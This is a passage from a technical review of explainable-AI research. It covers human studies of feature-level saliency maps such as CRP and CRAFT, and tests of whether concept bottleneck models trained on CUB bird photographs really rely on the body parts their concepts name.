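Participants in these experiments never saw an ordinary saliency map of the feature. Achtibat and colleagues tested their Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) maps, which show how a channel contributes to a class score, on a different task. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image as a clue. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and said whether the border had affected the prediction, with a separate group of 25 crowdworkers for each method. The table shows how often they answered yes for some of the methods.

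| Explanation | Network that used the border | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP maps with example images | 89.1% | 27.4% |
| Grad-CAM class map | 74.9% | 47.4% |
| Integrated Gradients class map | 53.7% | 50.3% |

A helpful explanation makes the percentage of yes answers differ between the two networks. People who saw Integrated Gradients answered yes about half the time for either network, so they learned almost nothing about the border from the maps. People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with each of the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LRP.

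However, the CRP group saw both maps and example images for the relevant channels, cropped to the parts that mattered, while the other groups saw a single class map. The examples alone might have produced the improvement. Participants also knew that the border was the suspected clue, and they judged a class prediction rather than a channel's activation.

To isolate the effect of the maps, researchers need to compare the same explanation with and without them. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, did this. CRAFT finds features by cutting images of a class into crops, recording a layer's activations for each crop, and approximating the resulting matrix A as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

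A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction in the layer, and U shows how strongly each crop activates each direction. For a new image, CRAFT holds W fixed and finds the activations that best rebuild the layer's output. It then produces a feature-level saliency map by using the derivatives of this calculation to trace each activation back to the pixels, for example with Grad-CAM.

The researchers tested CRAFT with a benchmark by Colin and colleagues. Participants study images together with a network's predictions and explanations of them, and then predict the network's output on new images. Their score, called utility, is

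utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without them

so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped. There were three sets of images: huskies and wolves, where the network had a bias to discover; leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify; and red foxes and kit foxes, where the network made puzzling mistakes.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
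|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six class-map methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT features without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT features with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, adding the maps to CRAFT's explanations raised participants' average accuracy from 84.8% to 94.5%, compared with 61.6% for people without explanations. For leaves, accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 86.1%. For foxes, people given CRAFT's explanations, with or without the maps, were less accurate than people given none.

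This is the most direct evidence here that feature-level maps can help people, and suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the problem. The small difference for leaves could easily be due to chance. Because the participants predicted which class the network would choose, the results don't show whether the maps helped them understand what activates any single feature.

### Convincing, recognisable and predictive

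Studies with participants often measure something other than prediction. The three kinds of question below can give very different impressions of the same map.

| Question for the participant | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| How clear is this map? | whether it looks convincing |
| What does the highlighted region show? | whether people agree on a label |
| Which of these new images activates the feature more? | whether people can predict the feature |

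In the CRP study, the explanations that participants found convincing were not always the ones that helped them understand the model. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77%, but performed worst. They and the LRP group also rated their maps the clearest, while the CRP group rated theirs the least clear. Borowski and colleagues' participants were both more confident and more accurate with natural images, so confidence can be informative, but researchers still need to check the answers.

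*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) finds named visual concepts for a class, such as "yellow beak", and shows where they appear in an image. In one part of the study, participants rated sets of concepts on a 10-point scale, with averages of 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. But a language model had suggested the concepts from what is known about each class, so a list for a golden retriever that includes "floppy ears" would seem sensible whether or not the network used the ears.

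In another part of the study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five concepts. They also described each concept they recognised in one or two words. The researchers converted these descriptions into vectors and measured their similarity. Different people should describe a good concept similarly, and their descriptions should differ between concepts of the same class. Agreement alone is not enough, because participants would agree perfectly if they all wrote "beak" for every concept of a bird, even though the concepts would not help tell features apart.

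Fel and colleagues tested whether people could see what a feature's image crops had in common, without asking them to describe it. They showed people five crops, four from one CRAFT feature and one from another feature of the same class, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The four crops evidently shared something people could see, but it may not be what activated the feature. Crops of a dog's eyes, for example, usually contain fur as well, so people could have relied on the fur even if the feature responded to the eyes.

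Only prediction tests whether participants understand the feature, because only predictions can be checked against what the network does. If a map of the "leg colour" score highlights the legs, people may find it clear and all call it "legs", even if the score depends on the head.

Participants may predict a model's output wrongly because they fail to spot a concept in a photograph, or because they spot it but misunderstand how the model uses it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) helps to separate these problems by having participants first recognise concepts in an image and then predict the model's output.

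Automatic scores can't replace these experiments. Borowski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Biessmann and Refiano in which automatic measures of explanation quality did not match people's rankings. That study and most similar ones tested explanations of a network's final decision, such as class maps, so the exact rankings may not hold for features. But the reason for the mismatch probably applies to features too. A deletion or insertion test compares a map with the network, whereas a prediction experiment also depends on what people notice in the map and how they generalise from it.

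### Why good predictions don't prove that a map is faithful

People can predict a feature's score accurately from an unfaithful map. Suppose the "leg colour: black" score depends only on the head, but a map wrongly highlights the legs. Participants conclude that black legs produce a high score. If the leg colour matches what the network infers from the head in 90 of 100 new photographs, participants who follow this rule will predict the score correctly in those 90.

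| Rule that participants learn | 90 ordinary photographs | 10 photographs in which legs and head disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the legs | 90 correct | 0 correct |
| Look at the head | 90 correct | 10 correct |

If people without a map were right half the time, the unfaithful map would raise their accuracy from 50% to 90%. They would have learned which photographs usually get a high score but would be wrong about why. Only the ten unusual photographs reveal the error, and a random sample of bird photographs might contain none like them.

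Covers can create such cases deliberately. If one copy of a photograph has the legs covered and another has the head covered, participants who trust the unfaithful map would choose the wrong copy. The occlusion task therefore tests what people have learned about the driving region more strictly than a choice between two whole images. It still needs a group without explanations, because people can rely on assumptions, such as that the main object matters. A group that sees maps of a different feature would also help show whether any plausible-looking map produces the same improvement.

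Participants' failure to predict doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, either. A faithful map may highlight the head without showing whether its colour, shape or texture matters, so participants might predict no better than before. If the map passes an insertion test but doesn't help people, the next step is to change how the feature is explained, for example by adding images that differ in only one of these properties.

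### Replacing people with a model

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 US dollars. An SAE can have several times as many units. Some researchers therefore ask a model that can interpret images to judge features instead.

Mencattini and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the maps of Spatial-SAE and ordinary SAEs. The model wasn't told which SAE had produced each map, which protects against favouring one of them. But the researchers recruited no human participants, so they had no human ratings to compare with the model's. The ratings also measure whether a map looks right and has a recognisable subject, not whether the judge can predict the unit's activation on new images.

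A more informative test would give the model the same prediction tasks as people. Zimmermann and colleagues released their participants' responses partly so that others could develop automated measures and check them against human performance. Such a check has to compare individual units, because matching averages can hide complete disagreement:

| | People | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 90% correct | 60% correct |
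| Unit B | 60% correct | 90% correct |
| Average | 75% correct | 75% correct |

These invented results would make the judge look like a perfect substitute for people on average, but its results would point to the wrong unit as easier for people to understand. A judge that is right about both units 99% of the time would be no better as a substitute. It might detect patterns that people can't see, especially if it was trained like the network under test.

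In the 2023 study, two simpler measures did not reliably indicate which units people would find easier to predict. One was whether a unit's activation maps had a clear, localised peak, which may make a map look more convincing. The other was whether the unit was active on fewer images.

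## Bird-part concepts: several kinds of evidence on the same models

Between 2021 and 2026, five teams tested whether concept scores trained on CUB depend on the body parts they are named after. All five used the same bird photographs, but their methods ranged from saliency maps to blurring a wing and measuring the score again. Comparing their results shows which conclusions hold without a saliency map.

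### Where the labels come from

For each photograph in CUB, one crowdworker recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes and rated each answer on a certainty scale that starts at "not visible". The attributes form 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern, according to *SUB* (2025), a benchmark built on CUB. The dataset also marks each of 15 body parts with a single point, called a keypoint, and notes whether the part is visible.

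Most CBMs train on class-level labels (the majority vote for each species) instead of per-image labels (the workers' own answers). Saralajew and colleagues trace this practice to Koh and colleagues (2020), who also dropped the attributes that too few species had, leaving 112.

Voting removes some careless answers, but it also removes real differences. Male and female mallards look very different, yet they have identical class-level labels.

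The two sets of labels agree 82% of the time, and only about 84% of the time on the answers the workers were most certain of, so uncertain answers are not the main cause of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker recorded an attribute that the vote had marked as absent. In the rest, the worker did not record an attribute that the vote had marked as present, for instance because the part was hidden.

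Saralajew and colleagues trained an ordinary CBM on class-level labels. Its predictions matched about 95% of those labels but only 81% of the per-image labels. The class-level labels also match about 81% of the per-image labels, so the network had evidently learned something close to each species' list of attributes.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 82% as the highest match possible for a network that reports only what is visible. This limit is slightly too strict, because the worker was sometimes wrong and the vote right. But such a network could reach 95% only if worker errors explained most of the disagreements, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% figure for the most certain answers.

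### Maps that missed the wings and legs

Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs in two ways. In independent training, the part of the network that computes the concept scores learns from the concept labels alone. In joint training, it also learns from errors in the species prediction. For both networks, the Integrated Gradients maps of "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps of "leg colour" missed the legs.

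The independently trained network had the same problem as the jointly trained one, so training to predict the species can't be the only cause. The labels could still be a cause, because class-level concept labels also reveal the species.

Several of the study's choices could have produced misleading maps. The photographs came from the training set, and both networks had predicted the displayed concepts correctly, so many scores may have levelled off where gradients are weak. The map for "leg colour" also combined the maps for all possible colours, including those the bird didn't have. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected problems with both the scores and the maps, but the study showed too few photographs to determine which was responsible.

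In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with LRP. They trained four CBMs with VGG-16 networks and class-level labels. The maps usually spread over the whole bird, and the eye was often one of the brightest spots. Different concepts also had similar maps. In a photograph of a Bewick's wren, for example, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" both scored above 0.99 and had nearly the same map. Sometimes an absent concept's map showed the same areas as a present concept's map with the signs reversed.

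Furby and colleagues conclude that the networks probably used the same evidence for different concepts. But some of the similarity between the maps could come from LRP itself. In the first seven convolutional layers, Furby and colleagues used one of the positive-only rules that Sixt and colleagues had shown to make the maps of different outputs converge.

The map for "dagger-shaped bill" did highlight the bill, but the maps for other concepts highlighted the same area in the same photograph, so the bill map would have been misleading on its own.

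Furby and colleagues also measured the distance from each map's brightest point to the keypoint of the named part. In images 299 pixels wide, it averaged about 100 pixels for LRP and plain gradients, and about a third more for Integrated Gradients. If body parts were spread evenly over the image, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 114 pixels. Birds are usually near the middle, so the actual error would probably be smaller. The maps may therefore have been no more accurate than this guess, which ignores the network. Plain gradients don't have LRP's convergence problem, so that problem alone can't explain the result.

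Their most convincing observation, which doesn't depend on a map, is that the networks correctly predicted concepts for parts that were not visible, such as "bill shorter than head" for a Le Conte's sparrow. The network must have used other evidence for that prediction, although it might still use the bill in images that show it.

### Scoring the brightest point

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned these observations into a benchmark covering several models. Their concept trustworthiness score takes five steps:

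1. Crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, so that all birds are about the same size.
2. Compute a map for one concept and enlarge it to the size of the image. For existing CBMs, this is a map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.
3. Draw a box of 90 × 90 pixels centred on the brightest point.
4. Count a hit if the marked location of the named part is inside the box.
5. Calculate the share of hits for each concept, then average over all concepts.

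As a formula, with C concepts and I_c as the set of images that have concept c, the score is

S = (1/C) Σ_c (number of hits in I_c / number of images in I_c)

If "grey forehead" has hits in 20 of 100 images and "white belly" in 40 of 100, their average is 0.3, or 30%.

The table shows the lowest and highest scores for five convolutional networks and three transformers.

| Model | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
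|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Hard CBM (yes-or-no concept scores) | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM (concepts added to a trained network) | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' full model | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most concepts in an ordinary CBM are untrustworthy. A box of this size covers 16% of an image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for such networks, so a randomly placed box would contain a given part up to 16% of the time. The ordinary CBM scores somewhat above 16% with convolutional networks and below it with transformers.

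The low scores for transformers are weak evidence against the concepts, because Grad-CAM++ shows positions in a late layer, after attention has mixed information between patches. This is less of a problem for convolutional networks.

Huang and colleagues support their interpretation with an example from one photograph. The map of "grey forehead" highlighted the bird's underside, and when they removed the whole head from the image, the concept's probability fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Even without the map, this is good evidence of a bad feature, because the score remained high without the forehead. But it is only one photograph, and they don't report what happened to the score when they removed the underside, which would have tested the map directly.

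The paper's own model compares 2,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, with every position in the last feature map. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the prototypes' highest similarities. Additional training terms align the feature map with the image, pull together the maps of concepts about the same part, and push apart the maps of concepts about different parts. Training requires knowing which concepts belong to the same part, but not where that part is.

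The last two terms directly shape the maps that the benchmark measures, so the higher scores could reflect better-placed maps rather than better concept scores. The models also use different kinds of map, because Huang and colleagues average prototype similarity maps for their own model instead of using Grad-CAM++. But in a separate test, when they blacked out the named parts, the accuracy of the full model's concept scores fell much more than that of a version without the extra terms, so at least some of the improvement was in the features.

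### Deleting parts from label-free models

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied CBMs that need no human concept labels. They used the language model GPT-4o to compile concepts such as "black beak" instead of using the 112 standard ones. Their model has one prototype for each concept, and they use CLIP to identify which concepts might fit each part of the image. Training then moves the region that drives each concept, estimated with a calculation much like Grad-CAM, towards the areas that resemble the concept's prototype.

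The models were tested on 300 annotated CUB photographs. For each concept that GPT-4o judged to be present, one test checked whether the highlighted region contained the marked part. Another test blacked out a box around the part and measured how much of the concept score remained. LfCBM and VLG-CBM are earlier label-free models.

| Model | Highlighted region contains the part | Score remaining after deletion |
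|---|---|---|
| LfCBM | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8% | 90.4% |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 72.4% | 79.3% |

The first measure favours their model because training optimised a similar map. The model's highlighted regions also covered more of the marked box than LfCBM's (51% versus 38%), but their IoU was only slightly higher (29.7% versus 28.3%). This suggests that the regions were larger, which makes them more likely to contain the part.

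The deletion results don't have these problems. They show that the new model depends more on the named part than the earlier models do, but even in the new model most of each score remained after deletion. The percentages understate the change, however. The reported figures imply an average starting score of roughly 0.86 for LfCBM. If deletion reduced such a score to 0.5, which means "undecided", 58% of it would remain.

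Jeon and colleagues didn't black out an unrelated part for comparison, so some of the drop could come from the black box itself. Raman and colleagues did use such a control. They also found that, on CUB, even large masks over the tail barely changed confident predictions about the tail.

### Concept scores that see one small patch

Saralajew and colleagues avoided attribution methods by using BagNet-33, a BagNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels. They cropped the photographs around the bird and resized them to 224 × 224 pixels. For each concept i, the network computes a vector zᵢ(p) at every position p and compares it with a learned vector wᵢ. The concept score is the highest similarity:

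sᵢ = max over p of cos(zᵢ(p), wᵢ)

The score comes from a single patch whose location is known exactly. The network never sees the keypoints, so nothing in training requires that patch to be near the named part. If the patch is in the wrong place, the error can't come from a saliency method, because none is used to locate it.

They trained one version of the network on class-level labels and another on per-image labels. A concept counted as correctly located if the centre of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the part's keypoint. They included only cases where the part was visible, the crowdworker was fairly certain, and the network had correctly predicted the concept as present. The table shows the share of correct locations.

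| Named part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the network mostly used the head, even for concepts about the wings or the body. The head identifies the species well, and under these labels the species determines every concept. With per-image labels, the locations the network used were more balanced.

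A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a random point would sometimes count as correct. Tail and leg concepts scored at or below this chance level with both kinds of label. For "leg colour", this is much stronger evidence than the original saliency maps, because the legs were visible and the prediction was correct, but the patch that produced the score was almost never near them.

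The keypoint test has limits. A keypoint marks only one spot, so a patch at the tip of a large wing could be on the right part but too far from the point to count. The network's grid has one position every 8 pixels, which may be too coarse for small parts such as legs and tails. Because the test uses only the maximum similarity, it would record only the head even if a wing patch had almost the same similarity as the head patch.

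Another test measured how often a concept's patch was closer to its own part than to a different part with the same attribute. For "brown wing", for example, the patch should be closer to the wing than to the breast. The network trained on class-level labels succeeded in 51.9% of cases and the one trained on per-image labels in 56.9%, where chance is 50%. Per-image labels improved grounding, but the network trained on them was still poor at distinguishing nearby parts.

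The patch size also affected how much information the concept scores contained about the species. For networks trained on class-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the scores alone.

| Network | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, large receptive field | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 43% |
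| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 16% |

For comparison, classifiers given the crowdworkers' per-image answers reached at most 37.5%, so the ResNet50 scores contained much more species information than people had recorded in the attributes. Much of it probably came from outside any single patch, although the networks differ in more than patch size. Joint training added species information to the 33-pixel network, raising species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell to 70.6%.

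### Blurring the named part

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the named part and remeasured the concept score, using the 33-pixel network and a concept embedding model (CEM), the CBM variant that has a vector for each concept. Both were trained on class-level labels. As controls, they blurred random areas and unrelated body parts. The last two columns below follow from the differences they report.

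| Model | Drop, named part | Drop, random area | Drop, unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-pixel network (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

The two rows use different scales, photographs and preprocessing, so 0.437 and 0.034 can't be compared directly, but the values within each row can. In the 33-pixel network, blurring the named part had about five times the effect of blurring a random area, but only about one and a half times the effect of blurring an unrelated part. In the CEM, blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect as blurring the named one.

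The average for the 33-pixel network combines very different results for the head and for other body parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average. For concepts about other parts, blurring the named part lowered the score by only 0.135. This difference agrees with the locations of the patches and makes it unlikely that near-ties explain the preference for the head.

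Blurring preserves colour, and many of CUB's concepts are colours, so a small drop could mean the evidence survived the blurring. The CEM's scores are also probabilities, which change little near 1 even when the raw scores behind them change a lot. If a raw score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. Repeating the test with a different filling and with the raw scores would address both problems.

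The CEM's species prediction changed in 19.4% of cases where its concept scores barely changed on average. This can happen because the CEM predicts the species from its concept vectors, which contain information that the scores lack. The CEM identified 76.9% of species correctly, compared with 69.7% for a classifier that used only its scores. Someone reading the scores would therefore often miss what changed the prediction.

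### How much the labels explain

The studies agree that many CUB concept scores depend heavily on something other than the named part. The maps alone couldn't establish this, but the removal tests and the 33-pixel network support it without relying on a saliency method. When a map for a concept such as "leg colour" misses the legs, a bad feature is now a better explanation than a bad map. The early maps could still be inaccurate, because a flawed saliency method can miss the legs even when the score doesn't depend on them.

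The agreement among the five studies is less general than their number might suggest, because they all use the same photographs and most of the networks learned from class-level labels. The 33-pixel network also differs from the networks that Margeloiu and colleagues mapped, so its exact patches don't show which pixels those networks used.

The species vote favours the head, whereas random mistakes in the labels would just make concepts harder to learn. Saralajew and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, since changing only the labels greatly reduced the preference for the head. The playing-card experiment is also consistent with it, because concept scores were poorly located when the cards always appeared in the same combinations.

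Per-image labels only partly solve the problem. They are noisy because only one worker labeled each photograph, and even accurate labels would leave real correlations, such as a dark head usually going with a dark back. The 33-pixel network also learned them less well. Its scores separated present from absent attributes at 0.70 with per-image labels and 0.83 with class-level labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of its weakness on tails and legs could therefore come from poor training data. More careful labels from several workers would show how much.

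### When using context is harmless

Some researchers consider it acceptable for concept scores to contain more than the named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If two species share every listed attribute, a model that uses only those attributes can't tell them apart. To be accurate, it needs

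I(Y; X | C)

which is the information about the species Y that the image X provides beyond the concepts C. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign leakage when a model uses this information to improve its predictions. Saralajew and colleagues share the view that leakage can be benign, but want to know where the extra information comes from before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

Whether it is harmless depends on how people use the score. Under class-level labels, "black legs" means "this species usually has black legs", so a network can reasonably infer it from the head. Someone who only wants to identify the bird may not mind, but the score is misleading if a user takes it to mean that the legs in this photograph are black.

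It can also cause trouble when users correct a score. Suppose someone sees grey legs and lowers the "black legs" score from 0.9 to 0.1. If that score measures head shape instead, the species predictor will have learned to use it as evidence about the head, and the correction could push the prediction in the wrong direction. Saralajew and colleagues raise this concern but don't test corrections.

A model may be able to attend to the right part without losing accuracy. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) gives each of 12 body parts its own attention map over the patch vectors of DINOv3, a vision transformer. The model predicts wing concepts only from the vector collected by the wing's attention map. During training, keypoints pull the centre of each attention map towards the right part. Keypoints for less than 1% of the training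 images raised pointing accuracy from near chance to about three quarters of its level with all keypoints. Species accuracy stayed within a point of a fully supervised baseline.

Ramachandram describes the grounding as structural, but the structure only determines which vector is used to score a concept. DINOv3 has already mixed information between patches, so a vector at the wing may also contain information about the head. This could explain why accuracy barely changed, whereas limiting the pixels to small patches lowered accuracy so much in Saralajew and colleagues' networks. BagNet being a weaker network could also explain the difference. Covering the head and measuring the wing scores would help distinguish between the two explanations.

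Changing a part without changing the species would be a more direct test. *SUB* provides 38,400 generated images of birds in which one attribute has been replaced, for example by giving a known species a different colour on one part. A concept score that follows the new attribute responds to what is visible, while one that still matches the species' usual attribute depends on other evidence. The images need checking because the generator may alter more than the intended part, and *SUB* reports that textures were the hardest attributes to replace.
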